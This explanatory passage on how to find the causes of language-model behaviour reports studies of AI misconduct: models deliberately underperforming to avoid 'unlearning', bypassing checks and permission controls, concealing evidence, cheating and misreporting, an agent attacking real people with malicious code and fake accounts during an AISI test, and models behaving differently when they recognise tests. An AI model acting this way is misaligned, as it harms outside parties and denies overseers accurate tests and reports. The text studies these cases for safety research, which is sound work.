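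Many parts of a model have nothing to do with chess or Russian, so a mechanist needs a rule for deciding which parts to leave out. Under Craver's rule, mutual manipulability, a part is a component of the mechanism if it lies inside the system, changing the part changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour changes the part. The annotated-game representation would qualify if switching it off turned the replies into English, and if messages that produced Russian replies also made it more active. Parts that only help the model recall the capital of Peru should fail both tests.

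Mutual manipulability has a logical difficulty. The Brains Blog's *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises Baumgartner and Casini's objection that an ideal intervention changes one thing independently of another, which is impossible when one is a part of the other. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, respond by treating the test as a source of evidence. On their view, a part is relevant because it lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output. This suits neural networks well, because "changing the behaviour" then means changing the prompt, which comes before the component in the computation and is separate from it.

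Mechanists also distinguish how a system could work from how it actually works. The secretary's short test messages would have given much the same results if the model responded to the proportion of English in a message rather than to the number of moves. A message with five moves and 300 words of English would help tell these mechanisms apart.

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of understanding an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical machinery. In the chess club case, a computational account might be that the model predicts what usually follows a text like this one, and that in its training data Russian commentary usually followed a long list of moves. An algorithmic account would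 describe how the model adds up the evidence from the moves and weighs it against the English words. The implementation consists of matrix multiplications on a chip.

Explaining a system at one level doesn't determine the explanation at the others, since many algorithms can solve the same problem. A computational-level explanation also assumes that the system has a problem to solve, and when the behaviour is unwanted, it may be unclear which one. For example, a reply in Russian fails at the club's task but may succeed at the pretraining task.

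These standards are mostly compatible. An investigator can use interventions to find the parts of a mechanism, describe them at one of Marr's levels, and then check that the description implies the behaviour.

### Why a complete record explains so little

The full list of weights comes close to meeting Hempel's standard because, together with the recipe and the prompt, it implies every logit exactly. But the list would hardly help the secretary, whereas the one-line formula for *d* would immediately show what happens if a member leaves out a move.

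Strevens's theory suggests why the shorter account is better. It starts from all the physical influences on an event, then removes or weakens the premises as far as it can while the event still follows from them. The remaining premises describe what made a difference. For the chess club's model, this would discard most of the digits of most of the weights, because small changes to them would leave the reply in Russian. Without a limit, the procedure could also weaken "a rock hit the window" to "a rock or a sonic boom hit the window", so Strevens requires the causes that an explanation groups together to be physically similar. If the model also answered questions about ballet in Russian, through a separate mechanism, "the message was about chess or ballet" would be a poor explanation for the same reason.

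Philosophers disagree about how much detail an explanation should include. Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse gave a role to channels that open and close in the cell membrane, but did not specify the molecules involved. Craver therefore regards it as only a sketch of a mechanism, while critics answer that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mechanisms holds that an explanation of how something works needs some detail about its insides, but that more detail isn't always better. By this standard, the formula for *d* summarises the behaviour well but doesn't explain how the model produces it, because it describes only inputs and outputs.

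In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested whether standard methods of analysis can find the right description when data are plentiful. Their inspiration was Yuri Lazebnik's essay *Could a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), which imagined biologists studying radios as they study cells. They would collect many identical radios, shoot metal particles at them, and record which damaged component went with which fault. Such a list could be accurate without explaining how a radio works. Lazebnik's criterion for understanding a system was being able to fix it.

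Jonas and Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers had already photographed the chip and mapped the connections of all 3,510 transistors, accurately enough to run old video games in simulation. Students learn that such a processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to circuits that add or store them. Jonas and Kording asked whether the methods would lead anyone to that explanation.

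They first removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. When removed, 1,565 transistors made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 affected some games but not others. It would be wrong to call one of these 385 a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and none is specific to a particular game.

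Other methods also produced results that looked meaningful. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although none of the five examples shown was directly involved in setting that brightness. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions found some real connections and missed others. Another method summarised the whole chip's activity in six signals, some of which followed the processor's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. These matches were correct, but they revealed little about how the chip processes information.

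Jonas and Kording attribute part of the failure to the behaviours they studied, because starting a game uses many of the processor's functions at once. They think removing transistors could have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. Researchers who study language models have an advantage here, because they can write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. The study is still a warning to them, since their main methods also include removing components and looking for units that respond to something specific.

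### Do networks contain explanations?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as the search for explanations with four properties. Such an explanation is model-level, meaning it concerns the network and not the software around it. If the chess club's website passed long replies through a translation program, studying the network would not explain why those replies were in Russian. The explanation is also ontic, meaning it refers to things that exist in the network and not to convenient fictions. It is causal-mechanistic, meaning it follows the process from input to output without gaps. This rules out explanations that cite only a purpose, a general law or a statistical connection of the kind Salmon relied on. It is also falsifiable, meaning some test could show it to be wrong.

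Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that such explanations exist. A network that does well on new data must have learned regularities in its training data, and regularities make a short description possible. They conclude that the computation inside the network is an implicit explanation of its output, which researchers can extract. A researcher's account is then faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps, and not only its outputs, match those of the network.

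One can object that a mechanism isn't an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mechanisms warns against confusing a mechanism with the models people use to describe it. A volcano contains the causes of its eruptions, but it would be odd to say that it contains an explanation of them. The claim that networks contain explanations is more plausible if it means only that they contain mechanisms which a true explanation could describe.

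People might also be unable to understand the explanation. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file compresses a document without making it easier to understand. A network might rely on "alien concepts" that nobody can translate into human terms. They call the assumption that this is rare or unimportant "Explanatory Optimism". They say that the field depends on it, but offer no argument that it is true. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, describes an encouraging study in which researchers extracted a strategic concept from the chess program AlphaZero and taught it to grandmasters. Nanda knows of no other example, and thinks that chess is an easier setting than most.

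Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that a network has one true set of parts. With some methods, the number of features a network's activity is split into depends on settings the researcher chooses. Many researchers see this as a sign that they haven't yet found the right division. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the correct level. The activity of one part, such as a neuron firing, usually has a mechanism of its own. They recommend judging a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and control for a given purpose.

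Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept much of this. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and agree that the best explanation depends on what the reader knows and wants to do. The two positions are compatible if a network's computation makes some descriptions false but leaves more than one true. If the chess model responds to the proportion of English, "it counts moves" is wrong at any level of detail. But "a representation of Russian text" and "a representation of Russian chess commentary" could both be accurate at different levels of detail.

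### From findings to a mechanism

Suppose researchers find a direction in the chess model's activations that tracks the number of moves. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (November 2026), Hu, Jiang and colleagues draw on neuroscientists' past mistakes to explain what else is needed to go from such a finding to a mechanism.

Every finding depends on how researchers measured it, so they should check whether another method gives the same result. They should also treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. The count of moves might be represented by a single neuron, a direction or a whole population of neurons, and a method that returns neurons doesn't show that neurons are the right unit. Researchers then have to show that the model uses the information. In human vision, an object's category can be read from activity in many brain areas, but only some of that activity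 predicts how people categorise the object.

If removing the direction changes the reply, the direction matters, but we still don't know what it does. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing at once when researchers temporarily silence a certain brain region but recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. The birds stopped singing because the sudden silencing disturbed other areas further along. An investigator should therefore say what operation a part performs and test predictions that follow from it. For instance, if the direction counts moves, setting it to "three" should have the same effect as deleting moves from the message.

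Separate experiments are needed to find out how the parts depend on one another. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a mouse's motor cortex while it was preparing a movement, activity soon returned to its earlier pattern. When they silenced both sides, it didn't recover before the movement was due. It took both experiments to show that each side can restore the other. Hu and colleagues recommend then going back to ask whether the original unit was the right one. In some language models, the algorithm stays much the same during training while the components that carry it out change, which suggests that the algorithm is the better unit to describe.

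Williams and colleagues add that behaviour remains a source of evidence throughout. How a model responds to unusual inputs, and how it fails, can count for or against a proposed mechanism before anyone examines the model's internals, as the message with 300 English words would.

### A physics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues propose a different kind of explanation in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026). They argue that a mathematical theory of how networks learn is emerging, and they call it learning mechanics. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. The theory would use the architecture, the data and the rule that updates the weights to predict overall quantities, such as how a model's performance improves with its size. They write that the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, by which they mean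 that nothing about training is hidden. In Humphreys's sense, though, that complexity makes the process opaque.

Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, and similarities between networks that differ in design. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. If such similarities are widespread, many details of a particular network make little difference to what it does, and an explanation can leave them out. However, the extent of the similarities is uncertain and sometimes depends on how researchers measure them.

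Some sceptics point out that people have looked for such a theory for decades. Simon and colleagues answer that the successes of deep learning are recent, and that researchers now have far more to measure. They also concede that a theory covering large language models will take a long time, and that learning mechanics can't answer questions about meaning by itself. It might one day predict how much Russian commentary a model must read before it learns to continue a list of moves in Russian, but someone would still have to examine the chess club's model to find out that it had learned this.

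### How much understanding is enough?

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a full account of a network. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he once hoped to understand everything important in a model, which seemed possible after he worked out from the weights alone how the small network performed modular addition. He wanted this for safety. If researchers understood nearly all of a model and found no deception, the unexplained part would be too small to contain any. He no longer expects this to work because large models have turned out to be too messy, and he compares a safety guarantee for one to a guarantee that a particular person will never betray you.

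In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes what his team does instead. It picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a task on current models that resembles it, and judges each method by whether it helps with the task. In one of his examples, from Anthropic, the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in safety tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user. Subtracting that difference while the model ran seemed to stop it from treating the tests as tests. The researchers didn't need to explain how the model recognised a test.

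There is also a good case for seeking more complete explanations. A method that works without a known mechanism may fail in new conditions, and nobody will know when. In Anthropic's case, the subtraction may have altered other things too, and by Hu and colleagues' standards it shows that the direction matters but not exactly what it does. A partial explanation also can't rule out problems in the part it leaves unexplained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that guarantees about critical systems may require far more precise explanations than monitoring or steering does. In Nanda's experience, full reverse engineering has been disappointing so far, but that doesn't show it is impossible. The Alignment Research Center is looking for explanations that computers can check, in order to get strong assurances without requiring a person to understand every step.

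For a single strange output, the pragmatic position is stronger, because an investigator who wants to stop the Russian replies doesn't need to know how the model stores the capital of Peru. Nanda also reports that his team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features. The team found them good at suggesting hypotheses when the researchers didn't know what was going on, but simpler methods did better once they knew which concept they were looking for.

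To judge whether a model meant to do something, researchers have to establish what the model represented about its situation and whether this led to the action. Stopping the behaviour is not enough. Nanda's team, for example, examined a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself and concluded that it was just confused. The table matches four purposes to the kind of explanation each one needs.

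| Purpose | Standard the explanation has to meet | What would be enough for the chess club |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | An intervention that reliably changes the behaviour, with a check for side effects | An added instruction to answer in the language of the question, tested on long games and ordinary messages |
| Judge intent | A mechanism at the algorithmic level, showing what the model represented and how that led to the action | Evidence on whether the model represented the member as a reader of English, and whether that affected the reply |
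| Predict new cases | A general rule, backed by enough of the mechanism to show where the rule stops holding | The formula for *d*, and knowledge of whether the model responds to the number of moves or the proportion of English |
| Give guarantees | A complete account of every route to the behaviour, or a proof that limits how often it can occur | Proof that no English message of any kind can produce a Russian reply |

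## Looking for causes in the prompt, the setting and the training

An investigator can often find out what triggered an output, and sometimes what in training led to it, without examining the model's activations. This evidence is also the easiest to gather. Reading a transcript, the record of everything the model received and wrote, takes minutes. Changing the prompt and running the model again takes little longer, and anyone with access to the model can do it. Usually only the developer can search the training records, but a search takes far fewer resources than training a new model.

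Testing prompts and reading transcripts also makes it more useful to examine the model's internals later. The secretary of the chess club found by trial that a message with five moves triggers Russian and one with four doesn't. A researcher studying the internals can compare those two messages, and would hardly know where to start without them. Sometimes the transcript shows that the cause was a hidden instruction or a faulty tool, and no further investigation is needed.

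### What transcripts can show

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The setting explains part of what happened. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave the models access to the real internet.

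Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. It found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, although it could have missed incidents in transcripts that the first pass didn't flag.

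A transcript shows what came before an output, but not which part of it affected the output or what role training played. Anthropic also searched the models' training for the source of the biased reasoning in these incidents and found no single root cause.

### Editing prompts by the thousand

A prompt counterfactual is a changed copy of a prompt, which an investigator runs to see whether the behaviour changes too. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system developed at Anthropic in which AI models run such experiments on a large scale.

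CHIVE first runs the model under study on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them, and writes a fixed yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour. An investigating agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects new responses, and has another model answer the fixed question for every response. The agent tries to refute rival explanations as well as confirm its preferred one. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's conclusion. Each investigation costs one or two dollars.

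In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function computes

floor(random × max) + min

where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left everything else alone, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. The earlier formula for comparing two rates puts this difference at about 6.5 standard errors. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The agent concluded that Gemma relied on what the names suggested and not on the arithmetic.

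In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", a cause few people would have guessed. With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy.

With 30 responses per version, the standard error of a difference is at most about 13 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues therefore count an edit as changing the behaviour only if the rate moves by at least 50 points, count it as not changing the behaviour if the rate moves by 15 or less, and discard the edits in between. These thresholds are sensible, but they limit CHIVE to common behaviours and to causes with large effects. A behaviour such as answering in Russian in 0.8% of runs would not pass the first screening.

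The data are also skewed towards behaviours with a simple explanation. Karvonen and colleagues filter out outputs that shift for no apparent reason, as when a trivial edit changes the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. They also drop about a tenth of the remaining edits because the effect did not recur, and a further tenth because the edit changed more than one thing. They rely only on the measured rates, since many of the agent's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

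### Interpretability tools against a plain reading

CHIVE's experiments provide thousands of questions with known answers, so Karvonen and colleagues used them to test tools that read activations. They showed a predictor, usually the model Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit. The predictor had to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. One version saw only the transcript. Others could also make five queries to one of three tools:

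- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words;
- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the features active at a position.

None of the tools helped the predictor tell true claims from false ones. Karvonen and colleagues measured this as the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the activation oracle and the sparse autoencoder each changed this score by −0.005 and the natural-language autoencoder changed it by −0.012, all indistinguishable from zero. The result was the same for a second target model, for predictors from OpenAI and Google, and with more queries. An overnight attempt to improve each tool's prompts and settings using another AI model also failed.

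The predictors did use the tools' output. In the randomNum case, the natural-language autoencoder described the function as probably generating a number between min and max, which helped the predictor see that the names were misleading. In other cases the output missed the relevant fact or supported the wrong prediction, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The tools nearly always described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were usually visible in the transcript anyway, but they left out the connection between the two. Among the claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6%.

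The same kinds of tools had done well in "auditing games", where researchers secretly train a quirk into a model and an auditor has to find it. They probably did better there because such training leaves detectable traces in the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) reports that training on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on the first few tokens of random text, and that the shift reveals the subject. An auditor can therefore look for a concept unrelated to the text. In CHIVE's cases the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, so the auditor has no out-of-place concept to look for.

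The finding provides little evidence about methods that change activations, which Karvonen and colleagues excluded because intervening on the model comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to predict. It also doesn't show that the missing connection is absent from the activations, since better tools might reveal it. Nobody knows how high the best possible predictor could score, because some results may be unpredictable without running the edit.

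Developers mostly use such tools on harder questions, which no prompt edit can settle. Anthropic publishes a long report, called a system card, with each model it releases, and some of these reports use activation readings to support statements about what a model believed. Karvonen and colleagues discuss the statement that a model regarded its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check without that belief, which is a claim about cause. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive until somebody tests them with an intervention. That seems right, because although more sophisticated behaviour may have clearer internal representations than a coding mistake does, there is little reason to trust a tool on harder questions when it adds nothing on questions where its answers can be checked.

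One defence of the tools is that they suggest hypotheses, which Nanda's team found sparse autoencoders good at. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause, including one where a model answered English prompts in Russian. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Four cases is a small sample, and people who know the answer may unintentionally hint at it in their descriptions. Still, the experiment suggests that plausible hypotheses are easy to generate and that the difficulty lies in choosing between them.

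### Mistake or misconduct?

It is harder to explain why an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) has done something that looks like cheating or sabotage. It may have misread its task, which clearer instructions could fix. If it represented the user as objecting and went ahead anyway, the problem is much more serious. Researchers in model forensics try to tell these cases apart. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure in *Model Incrimination* and practised it in six artificial environments where models behave in worrying ways.

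The investigators start by reading the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, to form hypotheses. They then test these by changing the environment. No one can look up the true motive, so they want several independent experiments to agree. A "motive" here can be a short description that predicts what the model does across many situations, and it need not be humanlike.

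In one environment, the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking has to add an automatic check to a software project and then save its work. The project already contains many errors that the check detects, so the check blocks the save. The model can fix the errors or violate its instructions by getting around the check. It got around the check in 13% of runs, and it often mentioned in its chain of thought how much work fixing the errors would be.

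The rate of workarounds fell steadily as the researchers removed errors, as expected if the model was avoiding effort. Another hypothesis is that the model misunderstood the task and treated the errors as outside it. If so, it should sometimes have recommended leaving the errors alone when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues conclude that the model has a real tendency towards less effort.

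They were less sure whether the model represented the user as disapproving. To test this, they let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. A model that was hiding something should prefer a narrow review after a workaround, but they never saw this preference. This is only weak evidence that the model wasn't hiding anything, because it may have recognised the test or not understood the purpose of the choice.

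Related experiments by the same group suggest that apparent self-preservation can be confusion about what the user wants. DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model, took an arithmetic test after reading a document warning that any model scoring above 50% would undergo "unlearning" and would not be released. It deliberately scored low in 60.5% of runs, and its chain of thought was full of uncertainty about whether the user wanted a low score. When the researchers rewrote the materials to make clear that the user did not, the rate fell to 4.2%. The same changes took OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero. This is good evidence of confusion, though the rewriting also made the warning less prominent, which might account for some of the drop.

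An edit that has little effect can also mislead researchers about what caused an output. While improving a company's email asking investors for money, the model Kimi K2.5 found files showing that the company's main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning for the investors. Removing the ethically troubling content cut this to 35%, while changing the country to Sweden had almost no effect, at 59%. But after the researchers removed several other reasons for concern, including signs that the company was misleading investors, the same change of country cut the rate from 19% to 3%. The country did matter, but the other reasons had been enough without it, just as the reply stayed in Russian when one of twenty chess moves was deleted.

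### Replaying a real incident

On 28 July 2026 the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* traces them to a routine test of hacking ability, in which AI agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The agents had open internet access, and some safety filters were off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI found that no harm resulted.

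According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test repeatedly, in 9 of its 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the rate is 11% to 35%.

*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported that in August AISI did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, its actions were a mistake, though a dangerous one. To examine this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the test in simulated copies of the original setting and varied what they told the model (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They also asked the model directly about the limits of its task.

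In the replays, as in the incident, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. AISI (2026) also reports that telling the model the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. If a false belief had caused the attacks, correcting it should have reduced them, so this result is evidence that the attacks were not an innocent mistake.

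It doesn't settle the question, because an instruction can fail to change what a model represents. The replays really were simulations, and Mythos 5 may have treated the sentence about a real person as part of the scenario. The direct questions help to some extent, because the model frequently attacked even in situations where its answers stated that an attack would harm real people. But the model might represent the target as real when answering a question and as simulated when carrying out a long task.

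Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was particularly pronounced in Mythos 5. They advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They also warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor, presumably because a monitor that reads the chain of thought will find an excuse for the behaviour there. Anthropic described the conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

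Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and stated more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the attacks declined. Better training may have made the models safer, or the models may behave better when they detect a test. Replays alone can't easily separate these explanations, because every replay is a test. They also don't show what in training made Mythos 5 act as it did.

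### Asking the model

Asking a model why it did something is the easiest way to investigate, but the answer may be false. The model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, and its training data is full of plausible reasons that people give for what they do. A model could in principle report on its own earlier processing, because its attention heads can use vectors computed at earlier positions. But ordinary training doesn't make it do so reliably, and Claude has given a false account even of how it added two numbers.

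In the experiment with the investors' email, Kimi K2.5 made the kind of error to expect. It named real influences on its warnings, but how often it cited each one did not match the size of its effect. When it had to justify the warnings, it cited protecting investors in 100% of cases, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. But removing the ethical content had roughly three times the effect of removing any other single factor.

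Answers also depend on who the question is about. In another of the group's environments, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number using unreliable hints, and in most runs it cheated by opening the file that contained the number. When asked afterwards whether this was a legitimate solution, it answered yes about 80% of the time, but it never did so when asked about the same conduct in the third person.

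A chain of thought should be better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the model writes it first and every later token can depend on it. One experiment measured this influence. DeepSeek R1 found a note, apparently from an earlier copy of itself, admitting to having tampered with a test. When asked whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 concealed the note in 46.9% of runs. When the culprit was a human whistleblower, it did so in only 7.4%. In its chain of thought, R1 often argued that it was the same model as the earlier copy and should act consistently. Regenerating the reasoning whenever it contained a sentence about the earlier copy lowered the concealment rate to 33%. These sentences therefore influenced the answer, but removing them reduced concealment only about a third as much as making the culprit human did. The rest of the difference may have come from other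 sentences, or from computations that never appeared in the text.

Karvonen and colleagues found many reasoning-model behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought, which was sometimes misleading. They also tried to train models to explain themselves better. Earlier attempts had mostly used planted hints. A researcher adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)" to a question, and if the model's answer changes, the hint must have mattered. This gives a clear ground truth for checking the model's explanation, but what the model learns may not carry over to other questions. One such method improved a measure of faithfulness by 35 percentage points on questions with hints but by only 2 on general benchmark questions.

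Karvonen and colleagues instead trained two models on CHIVE's experiments to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would have changed their own behaviour. Both models improved greatly, including on planted hints, which they had not seen in training. They became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

A model might learn to predict its own behaviour from examples alone, without examining its internal states. If it does examine them, it should predict its behaviour better than another model trained on the same examples. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, by training each to predict both its own behaviour and the other's. In both cases, the other model predicted the behaviour as well as the model itself did. Earlier experiments with hints had given mixed results, and larger models might differ.

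Training models to write free-form explanations worked less well. These helped weak models predict the results of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims were often wrong. For now, an investigator should use a model's account as a source of hypotheses to test.

### Where the goblins came from

Editing prompts cannot explain why a model acquired a habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company had to search its training process when its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins.

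After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. The company looked into the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time. Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and OpenAI investigated again.

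This time the mentions formed a cluster. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", came with a hidden instruction to be playful and to acknowledge that the world is strange. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The rate per response, compared with that of all other responses, was therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as high. A fashion on the internet would have spread more evenly. The users who chose Nerdy might have been unusually fond of fantasy games, but that could hardly explain why the habit grew from one model to the next.

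OpenAI suspected that the cause was the training that taught the model to adopt personalities. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses the model had produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to give responses with either word higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

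This could explain the mentions of goblins under the Nerdy personality but not elsewhere, since the reward applied only there. OpenAI therefore tracked the mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy instruction, and found that they rose together by nearly the same proportion. The company concluded that the habit had spread from responses with the instruction to those without it. Training often has effects outside the situation it targets, and some are far more serious. In emergent misalignment, for example, narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

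OpenAI also describes a loop that could have strengthened the habit. The reward favours playful responses, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then use some of the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforces the habit. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

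OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option, and OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to curb the mentions.

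The links in this explanation have different kinds of support.

| Link | Evidence | Tested by a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Most mentions came from the Nerdy personality | 66.7% of mentions in 2.5% of responses, and a drop when OpenAI retired it | Yes, though with no comparison group |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Higher scores for responses with these words in 76.2% of datasets | No, a correlation among responses to the same task |
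| The reward made the habit grow | Mentions rose during training under the Nerdy instruction | No, a correlation over time |
| The habit spread to other settings | Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the instruction | No, a correlation over time |
| Reused responses strengthened it | Many fine-tuning examples contained the words | No, the words were present, but their effect is unmeasured |

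The reward might have favoured something that often accompanies goblins, such as a livelier style, rather than goblins themselves. Replacing "goblin" with "problem" in the same response and scoring it again would test this with little compute. To test the later links, OpenAI would have to train copies of a model with and without the reward, and with and without the reused responses. OpenAI reports no such comparison. GPT-5.5 doesn't provide one either, because its high rate could come from the reward, the reused responses or both.

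The account is still convincing as a whole. The reward came before the effect, favoured exactly the odd words in question, and applied in the setting where they were most common, so it is very probably a cause of the goblins. It is much less certain how much the reuse of responses added.

### Estimating the influence of one example

OpenAI could search its data for "goblin" because the habit involves particular words. Other training examples may have encouraged whimsy without mentioning any creature, and a word search would miss them. Training-data attribution tries to estimate how much each example contributed to an output, whatever words the example contains.

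Because retraining the model without each example in turn is too expensive, the usual shortcut relies on gradients. The gradient of log *p* for a piece of text is a list with one number for each weight, showing how log *p* would respond to a small increase in that weight. In the simplest form of training, one step on an example *e* moves the weights by η ∇log p(e), where η is a small step size. The effect on some output *o*, such as a sentence about goblins, is then approximately

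change in log p(o) ≈ η ∇log p(o) · ∇log p(e)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In a model with only two weights, if the goblin sentence has the gradient (2, 1), an example with the gradient (1, 1) scores 3 and makes the sentence more likely. An example with the gradient (−1, 2) scores zero. Adding up such scores at several points in training estimates the example's total contribution. A related method, influence functions, estimates how the finished model would differ if the example had counted slightly less in training. It corrects for how the rest of the data would pull the weights back.

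These estimates assume small changes, but a long training run changes the model a lot. Redundancy is a problem here too, because if a thousand examples teach the same habit, removing any one changes almost nothing. A method that correctly estimates the effect of each removal will therefore give them all low scores. The calculation also takes a lot of compute, because each gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, and it requires the training data, which most developers keep secret.

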